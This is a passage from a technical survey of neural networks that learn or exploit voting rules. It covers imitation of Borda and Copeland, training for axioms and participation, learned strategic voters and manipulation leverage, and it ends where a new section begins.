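Suppose two voters have utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and a third has 1 for B, 0.7 for A and 0 for C. Total welfare is 2.8 for B, 2.7 for A and 0 for C. B is the best winner, A is nearly as good, and C is the last choice of all three voters. Now compare two networks that both give B a probability of only 0.1:

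| Probabilities of A, B, C | Imitation loss (target B) | Expected welfare | Shortfall from 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 2.25 |

Both networks have the same imitation loss, but the second has a clearly higher welfare loss because it usually elects a candidate whom everybody ranks last.

The two losses can also lead to different rules, because different utilities can produce the same ballots. Suppose that ten elections in the training data have identical ballots. A is better than B by 0.1 in six of them, and B is better than A by 1 in the other four. A network trained to copy the best winner learns to favour A, which is the right answer more often. A network trained on welfare learns to favour B, which is better by 0.34 on average.

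Anil and Bao wanted rules that maximise welfare, but they trained their network to imitate an "oracle" that chooses a winner using the voters' utilities. The network received only the rankings. They note that this training penalises all wrong winners equally, but they found it easier to optimise and left direct training on welfare to future work.

### Small networks and the Borda rule

Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016), in *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, used neural networks to study which voting rule comes most naturally to a learner. They simulated elections with three to five candidates and 7, 9 or 11 voters, who ranked the candidates at random. Each network had one hidden layer of 5 or 15 units and trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of these elections, with either the Condorcet, Borda or plurality winner as the correct answer.

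The networks ended up closest to Borda, whatever they were trained on. With three candidates and seven voters, networks trained on plurality winners chose a Borda winner in 97.35% of new elections and a plurality winner in only 87.38%. With five candidates and eleven voters, networks trained on Condorcet winners agreed with Borda 93.69% of the time, with *Copeland* 87.62%, and with plurality 69.44%. Copeland elects whoever wins the most head-to-head contests, so it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

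Burka and colleagues conjecture that people who have never studied social choice would, like the networks, choose roughly as Borda does. The ballot encoding suggests a simpler explanation for the networks' choices. Each ballot is a list of pairwise comparisons, with a 1 if the voter ranks A above B and a 0 otherwise. A candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters rank that candidate above a rival, which is a plain sum of these comparisons. Plurality is harder to express because A is first only if the same voter ranks A above both B and C. A small network with few examples is likely to learn something close to a weighted sum, and Borda is the only weighted sum of pairwise comparisons that treats all voters and all candidates alike.

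The pattern also weakens with more data. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) reports a later version of the study, in which networks trained on Condorcet winners resembled Borda with samples of up to 1,000 profiles but Copeland with larger ones. Adding layers made little difference.

### Larger networks

Anil and Bao trained networks with about 10 million parameters on random elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates. Each of the anonymous networks trained on about 20 million elections, and the plain networks trained three times as long. The target rules were plurality, Borda, Copeland, *maximin* and *Kemeny*. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. Kemeny finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible and elects its top candidate. Finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard,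 so elections for that rule had at most ten candidates. The table gives the share of new elections in which the network picked the right winner.

| Rule imitated | Set Transformer | DeepSets | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borda | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Copeland | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Kemeny | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

With enough data, a network can learn plurality perfectly, but Copeland remains hard for every architecture. With 29 candidates, Copeland depends on 406 pairwise majorities, and a single ballot can flip any that are close.

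The anonymous networks also worked in elections larger than any in their training. With 150 to 199 voters, the Set Transformer still matched Borda 99% of the time, but its accuracy on maximin fell to 74%, from 83% in elections of up to 49 voters. On real preferences (rankings of sushi, films and puzzles), every network matched every rule at least 96% of the time. Anil and Bao suggest that random elections are harder than most real ones. The real elections also had at most ten candidates, which makes the task easier.

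The networks that copied the oracle saw only the rankings, and their accuracy is how often they picked the candidate with the highest welfare. When each voter's utilities added up to 1 and were otherwise uniformly random, the networks picked the candidate with the highest total utility in 67% to 69% of elections, compared with 56% for Borda and 42% for plurality. With a welfare measure that also penalises inequality, the networks' accuracy was 65% or 66% and Borda's was 58%.

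Boutilier and colleagues derived the best possible rule for total utility, which scores each place in a voter's ranking by the average utility of the candidate ranked there. With three candidates and Anil and Bao's utilities, these averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The score for second place is one third of the way from last place's to first's, whereas Borda puts it halfway, which helps explain why Borda falls behind here. The optimal rule picked the best candidate 65% of the time, slightly less often than the networks, because it maximises average welfare, while the networks learned to pick the best candidate as often as possible. No network can beat it on average welfare, so networks are more useful for measures such as the one with the inequality penalty, for which Anil and Bao knew of no optimal rule.

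### What the encoding leaves out

*DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ballots with summary tables. One table counts how often each candidate appears in each place, as in the example above. A second counts how many voters prefer each candidate to each other one, and a third records only which candidate in each pair the majority prefers. The size of these tables depends only on the number of candidates, and they treat all voters alike, so even a plain network that uses them is anonymous, and about 100,000 parameters were enough.

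A summary of the ballots can lose information that a voting rule needs. For example, no network can learn plurality from pairwise counts alone, however long it trains, because two elections can have the same counts but different plurality results. If one election has the ballots ABC, BAC and CAB, and another has ABC, ABC and CBA, then in both A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 2 to 1. Plurality gives a three-way tie in the first election and elects A in the second.

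Matone and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 random profiles with 44 voters and 11 candidates. Some of their results, again as the share of right winners, are:

| Rule imitated | Place counts | Pairwise counts | Majorities only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.999 | 0.289 | 0.355 | 0.997 |
| Borda | 0.086 | 0.934 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| Copeland | 0.552 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
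| Instant runoff | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.446 | 0.106 |

The Borda network with place counts and the Copeland network with pairwise counts did no better than guessing among the 11 candidates, which would be right about 9% of the time, although each table contains everything its rule needs. An encoding can thus hold enough information in theory and still fail in training. The Copeland network given the table of majorities scored perfectly, well above Anil and Bao's 83%, in large part because it had little to do except count wins. Anil and Bao's elections also had up to 29 candidates.

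Matone and colleagues conclude that networks given all three tables generalise very effectively to other kinds of preferences, but their accuracy figures are less favourable for some rules. On real preference data, the network trained on Copeland still picked the right winner 97.7% of the time, but the accuracy of the one trained on Borda fell from 84.4% to 40.0%.

### Training against the no-show paradox

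Under some rules, a voter can get a better result by abstaining. Suppose an instant-runoff election has ten voters, of whom three rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and four rank them C, A, B. A and B tie for last place with three first places each. If an alphabetical tie-break keeps A in, B drops out and C beats A by 7 to 3. If one of the A-supporters abstains, A drops out instead, the two remaining A-ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 5 to 4. The absent voter prefers B to C, so abstaining gave them a better result. This is the *no-show paradox*, and a rule that never produces it satisfies *participation*.

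Matone and colleagues tried to eliminate the paradox through training. For a lottery, participation requires that voting honestly never lowers a voter's chance of getting one of her $k$ favourite candidates, for any $k$. If $V_k$ is this chance when she votes and $S_k$ is the chance when she stays at home, a natural loss is the largest value of $S_k - V_k$ over all voters and all $k$, or zero if no value is positive. They added a participation loss of this type to the imitation loss and trained the already trained networks further on 1,056 profiles.

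With all three tables as input, the participation loss fell to zero for every rule. For Copeland, it fell from 0.222, while the imitation loss rose only from 0.0000 to 0.0051. Matone and colleagues describe the resulting rules as empirically immune to the paradox, but there are several reasons for caution.

A network can pass the participation test by ignoring the ballots, because then abstaining changes nothing. If each of 11 candidates is equally likely to win, such a network has an imitation loss of about 0.165 on the scale of the published figures. The instant-runoff network had a loss of 0.163 and a perfect participation score even before the extra training. All eight networks given only pairwise counts ended with losses between 0.158 and 0.165, so the extra training appears to have produced rules that hardly respond to voters.

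The Copeland network with all three tables clearly responds to the ballots. But Matone and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy participation once there are at least four candidates and twelve voters. The network must therefore sometimes fail to elect the Condorcet winner or sometimes violate participation, even if the test profiles did not reveal it.

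The formula for the loss printed in the paper also subtracts in the wrong direction, so it penalises a ballot for helping the voter who cast it. If the code does the same, a score of zero does not show that voting never hurts the voter. A network that copied plurality almost perfectly from place counts had a participation loss of 0.247 before the extra training, although an honest vote under plurality can never hurt the voter. This is consistent with a reversed loss in the code, but errors in elections with 43 voters, a size that the network had not trained on, might also explain it. The experiment shows how to turn a condition on voters' incentives into a loss function, but it is weak evidence that the training removed the paradox.

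### Copying winners without copying principles

A network that usually picks Borda's winner might still violate principles that Borda always satisfies. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested this with three kinds of network, trained on plurality, Borda and Copeland in elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates. The first was a plain network, and the second was an image-recognition network that processed the profile as a picture. The third treated each ranking as a word and averaged the words' vectors, which made it anonymous in the same way as DeepSets. The networks could declare several winners, so ties did not prevent them from being both anonymous and neutral.

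To test neutrality, Hornischer and Terzopoulou randomly relabelled the candidates in each of 400 profiles 50 times. They counted a profile as a violation if the winners failed to follow the new labels in any of the relabellings. The word-based network trained on plurality picked the wrong winners in only 4.6% of elections, but violated neutrality on 19.5% of profiles. The other two networks also often violated anonymity. All three did well on the *Pareto principle*, never electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other.

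The neutrality test is strict. If a network with a 4.6% error rate made its errors independently, about 90% of profiles would contain at least one error among 50 relabellings. The actual figure is 19.5%, so the errors cluster on a minority of profiles. In those elections, the result can depend on the candidates' names, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

Adding relabelled copies of the training profiles did not solve the problem, since it improved neutrality no more than adding the same number of fresh profiles did. The copies did reduce the number of original profiles needed. Networks trained on 10% original profiles and 90% relabelled copies were about as accurate as networks trained only on originals.

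Hornischer and Terzopoulou then dropped the target rules and trained on the principles directly. For anonymity, the loss compares the network's output on a profile $P$ with its output on $N$ random reorderings $\pi_r(P)$ of the voters:

$$L_{\text{anonymity}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(P),\, f(\pi_r(P))\big)$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two outputs are and is zero when they are identical. The Pareto loss adds up the probabilities of candidates whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Other losses cover the election of Condorcet winners and *independence*, which requires that a losing candidate cannot overtake a winning one unless some voter changes how she ranks the two. A 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no rule can fully satisfy anonymity, Pareto and independence together, so training could at best yield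 a good compromise.

The table shows the percentage of profiles on which some known rules and trained networks satisfied each principle, in elections with up to five candidates. Every rule and network satisfied Pareto on every profile. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on the margins of head-to-head contests.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 |
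| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Plain network | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 |
| Word-based network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| The same, averaged over relabellings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 |

The averaged network beats Borda and comes close to Stable Voting. It is also a new rule, since it disagrees with each of the five most similar known rules on at least 9% of profiles. Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks learn to vote with principles when optimised for those principles directly. That is true of the Condorcet principle, but the perfect scores for anonymity and neutrality come from the architecture and the averaging. When a principle is a simple symmetry, building it in works better than training for it. The plain network was trained on the anonymity loss and still violated anonymity on more than a fifth of profiles.

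### Learned committee rules

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, made a similar comparison for rules that elect committees. They measured how often each rule violates 13 axioms, some about electing popular candidates and others about proportional representation. The elections had 50 voters and five to seven candidates, with voters' preferences ranging from random to identical. With so few candidates, a computer can check every possible committee and find the one that violates the fewest axioms. They then trained networks to predict these committees from the same three kinds of table that Matone and colleagues used.

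With seven candidates, the learned rule had an average violation rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.1% for a committee version of Borda, 4.3% for *proportional approval voting*, a rule designed for proportional representation, and 23.7% for random committees. The lowest possible rate was 0.9%.

The learned rule's lead over Borda comes from a single axiom, which extends the Condorcet winner to committees. Borda violated it 12.5% of the time and the learned rule 1.5%. On the other twelve axioms, Borda's violation rate averaged about 1.3% and the learned rule's about 1.7%. The overall average weights all 13 axioms equally, but which rule is better depends on how much weight that one axiom deserves.

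Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on only six of the axioms, which together imply the rest. These networks did worse even on the six, with an average violation rate of 6.9%, compared with 2.8% for networks trained on all 13. When no committee can satisfy a strong axiom, the weaker ones still indicate which committees are better. On real preference data, networks trained on a mixture of simulated preferences had a violation rate of 10.2%, which is far below the 30.3% for random committees but several times the rate in the simulations.

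### Honest ballots

All five studies assumed that every ballot cast was truthful, in both training and testing. Only the participation test by Matone and colleagues allowed any strategic behavior, letting one voter at a time stay home while everyone else voted honestly. The simulated voters ranked candidates by their true preferences, and the people who ranked sushi were answering a survey, so they had no election to influence. Caiata and colleagues considered only axioms that one can check from a single profile and its winning committee, which excludes strategyproofness because it requires comparing two profiles.

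None of these studies measured the misreporting gain. A network that faithfully copies Borda is as easy to manipulate as Borda itself, and a network that violates anonymity can be manipulated in another way. If the result depends on the order in which the ballots enter the network, a voter might gain by changing her place in the list without changing her ranking.

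## How voters learn to exploit a rule, and how much they gain

The studies so far trained the voting rule with honest voters. Researchers can also keep the rule fixed and train a network to cast the ballot that benefits a voter most. The network's results indicate how much a voter could gain by misreporting her preferences and how much she would need to know to do so.

### What a voter has to know

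A voter who knows the rule and sees every other ballot can work out her best lie, but real voters rarely know that much. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) gave simulated voters one of six kinds of partial information. The table shows what an A-supporter would learn from each kind in the five-voter election from the first section, where three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The *margin* of one candidate over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

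| Information | In the five-voter election |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | A has 3 first places, B has 2, C has 0 |
| Plurality ranking | A, then B, then C |
| Majority matrix | A beats B and C; B beats C |
| Margin matrix | A beats B by 1 and C by 1; B beats C by 5 |
| Qualitative margin matrix | B's win over C is the largest; A's two wins are equal and smaller |
| Sincere winner | B, if the rule is Borda |

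Under Borda, B wins by 7 points to 6, and the A-supporter can force a tie by submitting the ballot A, C, B. She can work this out from the margins alone. With $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, a candidate's Borda score is half the sum of $n(m-1)$ and the candidate's margins over all the others. That gives (10 + 1 + 1)/2 = 6 for A and (10 − 1 + 5)/2 = 7 for B.

The plurality scores would mislead her, since they show A in the lead. The majority matrix shows that C is weak, though it doesn't show that B is winning either. Because C is weak, it still makes sense for her to report A, C, B. If A is already winning, the lie probably does no harm, and if B is ahead, it may elect A.

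### How to measure manipulability

One common measure is the share of elections in which some voter has a profitable misreport. It ignores the size of the gain, and it counts opportunities that no real voter would notice. Holliday and colleagues instead measure the average *profitability* of the ballots that a trained network casts. If voter $i$ has the true ranking $r_i$ and submits $r'$, the profitability is

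$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(r', r_{-i}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i}))\big]}{\max_c u_i(c) - \min_c u_i(c)}$$

A profitability of 1 means that the lie replaced the voter's least preferred candidate with her favourite, and a negative value means that it left her worse off. The measure uses expected utility because Holliday and colleagues break ties at random. The A-supporter's utilities run from 0 to 1, and her lie raises her expected utility from 0.9 to 0.95, so its profitability is 0.05.

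For comparison, they calculate the same average for an ideal manipulator, who sees every ballot and always casts the best reply. The result is the average misreporting gain, rescaled to the voter's range of utilities. They also record how large a network must be before it learns to benefit from manipulation, as a rough measure of how difficult the manipulation is.

### Training the manipulators

Holliday and colleagues trained over 100,000 networks of 26 sizes, each for a particular rule, kind of information, number of voters (from 5 to 21) and number of candidates (from 3 to 6). Five of the eight rules have already come up: plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Stable Voting and Minimax (called maximin in the last section). *Black's rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. *Nanson's rule* repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda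 score. *Split Cycle* discards the narrowest victory in each cycle (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and elects whoever is then undefeated.

The elections came from three models. In the uniform model, every utility is an independent random number. In the Mallows model, ballots are random variations on a common ranking, so voters tend to agree. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and utilities depend on the distances between them.

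Each network received the voter's own utilities and one kind of information, and it assigned a probability to every possible ranking of the candidates (720 rankings for six candidates). For each training election, a program computed which ballots were best for the voter, and training pushed the network to put all its probability on those ballots. The honest ballot was included whenever no dishonest ballot would have been better for the voter. On average, a network trained for about 600 rounds of 512 elections each. Each trained network then cast its most probable ballot in at least 4,096 new elections in which everyone else voted honestly.

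In the uniform and Mallows models, large enough networks given only the majority matrix learned to gain by lying under all eight rules. This includes Nanson's rule, although finding a successful lie under it is NP-hard as the number of candidates grows. The gains varied greatly between rules, however, and were smallest in the spatial model.

As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks achieved a shrinking share of that gain. Plurality scores were of little use when there were many candidates. With six candidates, networks given these scores gained from lying under plurality and perhaps barely under Borda, but under none of the other rules.

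### Why Borda is easy to exploit

Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information, and learning to exploit it took a smaller network than learning to exploit Stable Voting. The five-voter election suggests why. The basic lie is to put the favourite's strongest rival last, which never lowers the favourite's score. The voter only has to guess who the rival is and avoid raising another strong candidate's score too much, and a list of who beats whom is a fair guide to both. Knowing the margins as well raised the networks' profit noticeably under Borda and Black's rule, but not under the others. Black's rule seems to be vulnerable because it uses Borda whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

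Plurality was also easy to exploit, since a voter needs only a poll to tell when to vote for someone other than her favourite. The candidates' order in the poll was about as useful to the networks as the exact scores.

### Why instant runoff resists

An ideal manipulator gains more under instant runoff than under several of the other rules, yet networks with limited information gained little. Consider an election with 17 voters, adapted from a proof by Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*

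| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 8 | D, C, B, A |

If everyone votes honestly, A drops out first and the lone A-supporter's ballot passes to B. C is now last with 4 votes and drops out, C's supporters move to D, and D, the A-supporter's last choice, wins by 12 to 5. If she ranks C first instead, B drops out after A, B's supporters move to C, and C beats D by 9 to 8.

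She can find this lie only if she foresees that her ballot will help eliminate C and knows where the B and C ballots will transfer next. A poll of first choices shows who is close to elimination but not where the ballots will transfer. The majority matrix shows that C would beat D, but not that C will be eliminated before facing D. None of the six kinds of information gives her both facts, which probably explains much of the rule's resistance to manipulation. For Borda, Minimax and Split Cycle, by contrast, the margin matrix contains everything a voter needs to calculate the effect of any ballot.

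Instant runoff resists manipulation only partly. Networks that knew only who would win under honest voting still gained 30% to 40% as much as the ideal manipulator. Holliday and colleagues gave each network only one kind of information, so a voter with both a poll and the head-to-head results could presumably do better than any of the networks.

### Why Minimax and Split Cycle do best

Overall, Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules. Under these two rules, the networks gained almost nothing from knowing who would win if everyone voted honestly, and this information sometimes led them to cast ballots that left them worse off on average. In the spatial model, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

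All three rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the spatial model usually produces one. A single voter can then do little under Minimax. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner and the voter prefers X to W. Her honest ballot already ranks X above W, so she cannot reduce W's margin over X. She can only rank some candidate Y, whom she likes less than W, above W, which reduces W's margin over Y by 2. If the number of voters is odd, this can at most turn W's win over Y by 1 into a loss by 1. X still loses to W by at least 1, so the best she can achieve is a tie between X and W. If the number of voters is even, W's margins are at least 2, so W remains undefeated and she gains nothing. The same limits hold for Split Cycle.

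Holliday and colleagues are cautious about this kind of explanation because Stable Voting also elects every Condorcet winner, yet its results were different. Ties may account for part of the difference. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when two candidates can be exactly level. With 10 voters, it produces fewer ties than Minimax, so one ballot can more often decide the winner outright.

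The experiment covers one strategic voter in a small group of honest ones. Holliday and colleagues did not measure how much the lies harmed the other voters. Their method handles at most six candidates because the network needs a separate output for every ranking.

### Language models as voters

Unlike a network trained on thousands of elections under one rule, a language model would have to work out a profitable lie from a description of the election. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* proposes testing whether models can do this, with 600 elections of five voters and three to five candidates under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a profitable lie exists and which lies are best. Exactly half of the elections contain a profitable lie.

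The benchmark measures attempts to manipulate separately from successes. Among elections where a profitable lie exists, the *discovery rate* is the share in which the model finds one, and the *near-miss rate* is the share in which it casts a dishonest ballot that does not help. Among elections where no profitable lie exists, the *false manipulation rate* is the share in which it casts a dishonest ballot. The benchmark also measures how often the model finds the best possible lie. The four prompts are instructions to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to bear in mind that honesty matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

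A voter who picks a ballot at random has a discovery rate of 22%, a near-miss rate of 71% and a false manipulation rate of 93%. A model's discovery rate must be clearly above 22% before its successes count as evidence of strategic skill. Random ballots succeed more often under instant runoff (30%) than under Borda (13%). This does not contradict the results for trained networks, because the benchmark includes equally many manipulable elections for each rule and so removes any difference in how often opportunities arise.

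The measure of attempted manipulation is rather crude because it counts every ballot that differs from the true ranking, even if the difference cannot affect the result. Under plurality, for example, a model that puts its favourite first but swaps two lower places is counted as attempting a manipulation, though the swap may only be a mistake. The paper reports these baselines but no results for language models, so it provides a way to test whether they vote strategically and no evidence yet that they do.

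### How many honest votes a lie is worth

How much a voter gains on average by lying depends on assumptions about how elections arise and on voters' utilities. Berker and colleagues avoid both by comparing a lie with extra honest votes. They define *manipulation leverage* as the smallest number $k$ such that, in every election with $n$ voters, adding $k$ or more copies of a voter's honest ballot gives her a result at least as good as her best lie would.

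In the five-voter Borda election, one extra ballot ranking A, B, C ties A and B at 8 points, and A wins the alphabetical tie-break, so lying helped the voter as much as one extra vote would have. In the 17-voter election under instant runoff, D can still win after 15 extra ballots ranking A, B, C, D if ties go to D. The lone A-supporter therefore needs 16 more people who agree with her to be sure of doing as well as she could by lying.

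The definition uses "$k$ or more" because adding more copies of a voter's honest ballot can give her a worse result. In a 27-voter instant-runoff election constructed by Berker and colleagues, one voter can get her third choice elected by misreporting her preferences. Adding 2 to 6 copies of her honest ballot elects her second choice, but adding 8 to 18 elects her last choice, because her favourite then survives long enough to eliminate her second choice.

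With $m$ candidates, Borda's leverage is $m-2$, however many people vote. An honest ballot gives a candidate at least one point more than any candidate ranked lower. A lie can raise that lead to at most $m-1$ points, so $m-2$ extra honest ballots add at least as much as the lie does. Under plurality, the leverage grows with the electorate. A voter can abandon a hopeless favourite to decide a close race between two others, but to do as well honestly, she may need enough extra ballots to bring her favourite level with a candidate who has half the votes.

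The table compares these values with the results for trained networks. The last column is for 21 voters and six candidates.

| Rule | Trained networks with limited information | Manipulation leverage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Highly manipulable | $m-2$ | At most 4 |
| Plurality | Highly manipulable | $(n-1)/2$, rounded up | 10 |
| Minimax | Among the least manipulable | About $n(m-2)/(m-1)$ | About 17 |
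| Instant runoff | Resistant | $n-1$ | 20 |
| Black's rule | Manipulable, like Borda | $n-1$ | 20 |

The rules rank in almost opposite order on the two measures, except for Black's rule, which does badly on both. Under Borda, profitable lies are common and easy to find, but none is worth more than a few votes. Under instant runoff and Minimax, they are rarer or harder to find, but the most powerful are worth as much as a large bloc of voters.

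Whether the worst case or the average gain matters more depends on what the voter could do instead of lying. Berker and colleagues have in mind someone who could drive like-minded neighbours to the polls, or a shareholder who could buy more shares. If lying takes such a person more effort than finding $m-2$ extra votes, she has no reason to lie under Borda. A member of a hiring committee cannot bring in more members, and lying takes her little effort, so the average gain is the better guide to what she will do. The worst case is useful when nobody knows what preferences the voters will have, because it holds for every profile.

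Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a lower limit on leverage than Borda for electorates of every size if it treats all voters alike and allows every candidate to win in some election. The result applies to learned rules too, so a DeepSets network that accepts any number of ballots and can elect any of ten candidates must, for some size of electorate, allow a lie worth at least eight votes. Training can still change how often such lies arise and how easy they are to find.

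### When the output is a ranking

Some rules return a ranking of all the candidates instead of one winner. To determine whether a voter gains by lying, researchers must then assume how she compares rankings. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives her one point of utility for each pair of candidates that the output puts in the same order as her true ranking. The *incentive ratio* is the largest possible ratio of her utility from lying to her utility from voting honestly.

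In one example, five voters rank four candidates, and the Kemeny rule returns the ranking D, A, B, C. A voter's utility is the number of candidate pairs, out of six, that the returned ranking puts in the same order as her true ranking. A voter whose true ranking is B, C, D, A therefore has a utility of 2. If she swaps B and C on her ballot, the rule returns C, D, A, B, and her utility rises by half, to 3.

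In the worst case, a voter can gain much more. With $m$ candidates, Kemeny's incentive ratio lies between $m(m-1)/2 - m$ and $m(m-1)/2$, which is between 35 and 45 for ten candidates. The ratio has no upper limit for any positional scoring rule, including Borda. Under these rules, honest voting can produce the exact reverse of a voter's ranking, which gives her zero utility, so a lie that puts even one pair of candidates in her preferred order makes the ratio infinite.

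Borda therefore has the best possible score on one worst-case measure and an infinite score on another. The ratio is infinite partly because it involves dividing by zero. A voter who goes from zero pairs to one gains less than one who goes from 20 to 30, but her ratio is larger. A learner that minimised the incentive ratio would concentrate on the voters who do worst under honest voting, while one that minimised the average gain might ignore them.

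Lederer also identifies a rule with a much lower incentive ratio of $m-2$, or 8 for ten candidates. The *Minimal Compromise* rule orders candidates by the worst place that any voter gives them, so a candidate whom nobody ranks below third comes ahead of one whom somebody ranks last. This limits the gains from lying, but the low ratio is a weak reason to use the rule, because the rule ignores most of what voters report. In a large electorate, somebody will probably rank each candidate last, and the tie-break then determines the whole order.

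### When every voter responds

In the cases so far, one voter lied while the others stayed honest. Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, let every voter learn at once. Their elections use approval ballots to choose a committee of $K$ members, with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Each voter is a reinforcement learner, a program that tries out ballots and adjusts its behaviour according to the utility it gets from the committee.

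They tested three rules that aim for proportional representation. Sequential proportional approval voting fills one seat at a time, and a ballot counts $1/(j+1)$ once $j$ of its approved candidates have seats. Under sequential Chamberlin–Courant, a ballot stops counting once one of its approved candidates has a seat. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal budget to spend on candidates they approve.

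When the learners knew everyone's preferences and could gain by lying, they reliably found a profitable lie. Often they withheld approval from their favourite candidate. For example, suppose that two seats are open under sequential proportional approval voting. Two voters approve A and C, two approve only A, and one approves only B. A takes the first seat with four approvals. The two ballots for C now count half each, so B and C tie at 1 and B wins alphabetically. If one of C's supporters leaves A off her ballot, A still wins the first seat with three approvals. Her ballot then counts in full for C, who beats B by 1.5 to 1, so both of her candidates win.

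When the learners knew only their own preferences and how preferences are distributed, they stopped using such tricks. They settled on *cutoff strategies*, in which a voter approves her top $k$ candidates and nobody else. A voter who withholds approval from a favourite risks that candidate losing. The cutoff $k$ was lowest under sequential Chamberlin–Courant, where approving a second choice can use up the whole ballot on that candidate.

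Bürgermeister and colleagues count a cutoff ballot as truthful because it never approves a candidate while leaving out one the voter prefers. But the voter still chooses $k$, the number of candidates to approve, strategically, and there is no single honest cutoff to compare that choice with. A count of untruthful ballots would therefore miss this kind of strategic behaviour.

The learned strategies are close to an equilibrium, in that no voter could expect to gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies. Each voter's utilities for all candidates add up to 1. If the bound is on that scale, it is looser than it seems, because with 20 candidates a voter's average utility for a candidate is also 0.05.

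Voters usually had lower total utility in the learned equilibria than they could have achieved by approving more candidates. This is plausibly because approving a fourth or fifth choice helps the rule find candidates whom many people like, but risks weakening the voter's support for her favourites. The elected committees were still proportional, in that every one belonged to the core and satisfied the other fairness axioms that Bürgermeister and colleagues checked. If they applied these axioms to the ballots cast, the axioms would have been easier to satisfy, because fewer groups of voters approve the same candidates when ballots are short.

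To look for a remedy, they simplified the game so that each voter chooses only a cutoff between 1 and $K$, which let them compute equilibria directly. They then required every voter to approve at least $0.4K$ candidates, rounded down. This raised total utility in about half of 576 experiments and lowered it in 3%. Lower minimums never did harm but helped less. The requirement had little effect under sequential Chamberlin–Courant.

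These figures measure how often welfare rose, but not by how much. For committees of fewer than five, the formula requires at most one approval, so it has no effect. The simplified game also assumes that voters meet the requirement by approving their next-best candidates. In a real election, a voter who has to approve four candidates but wants to support only two could add two who are certain to lose.

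## Training a rule against simulated strategic voters

All the learned rules so far were trained on honest ballots. A designer who expects voters to misreport their preferences can instead simulate strategic voters and fit the rule to the ballots they cast.

### The designer moves first

The designer announces a rule $f_\theta$, and the voters then choose their reports knowing how it works. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. If $s_i(\theta)$ is the report that voter $i$ chooses, the designer's problem is

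$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[W\big(f_\theta(s_1(\theta), \dots, s_n(\theta)),\, u\big)\Big]$$

where each report is a best reply to the rule and to the other reports:

$$s_i(\theta) \in \arg\max_{r}\; u_i\big(f_\theta(r, s_{-i}(\theta))\big)$$

The rule picks an outcome from the strategic reports, and the designer scores that outcome using the true utilities $u$. Borda then scores 3, not 4.7, in the five-voter election from the first section. The designer can calculate this score only for simulated voters, because a real electorate's true utilities are unknown.

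An exact solution is rarely feasible. Voting games usually have several equilibria, so the designer has to assume which one the voters will reach. Each change to $\theta$ can also change every voter's best report, and training makes many thousands of changes.

The strategic response is easy to compute when there is only one participant. In *Computer-aided mechanism design*, Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018) trained a network that offers one buyer a menu of items and prices. A second network, which needs no training, picks the entry that gives the buyer the highest utility. The buyer has no reason to lie, because she always gets her best entry. For two items, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer, the menu earned over 99.999% of the highest possible revenue. The designer can also replace the rational buyer with a different model of the buyer, such as one fitted to real behaviour.

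Each voter's best report depends on what the other voters report, so researchers use approximations. They either train the rule to make honest reporting nearly optimal or train a network to generate the strategic reports.

### Penalising the misreporting gain

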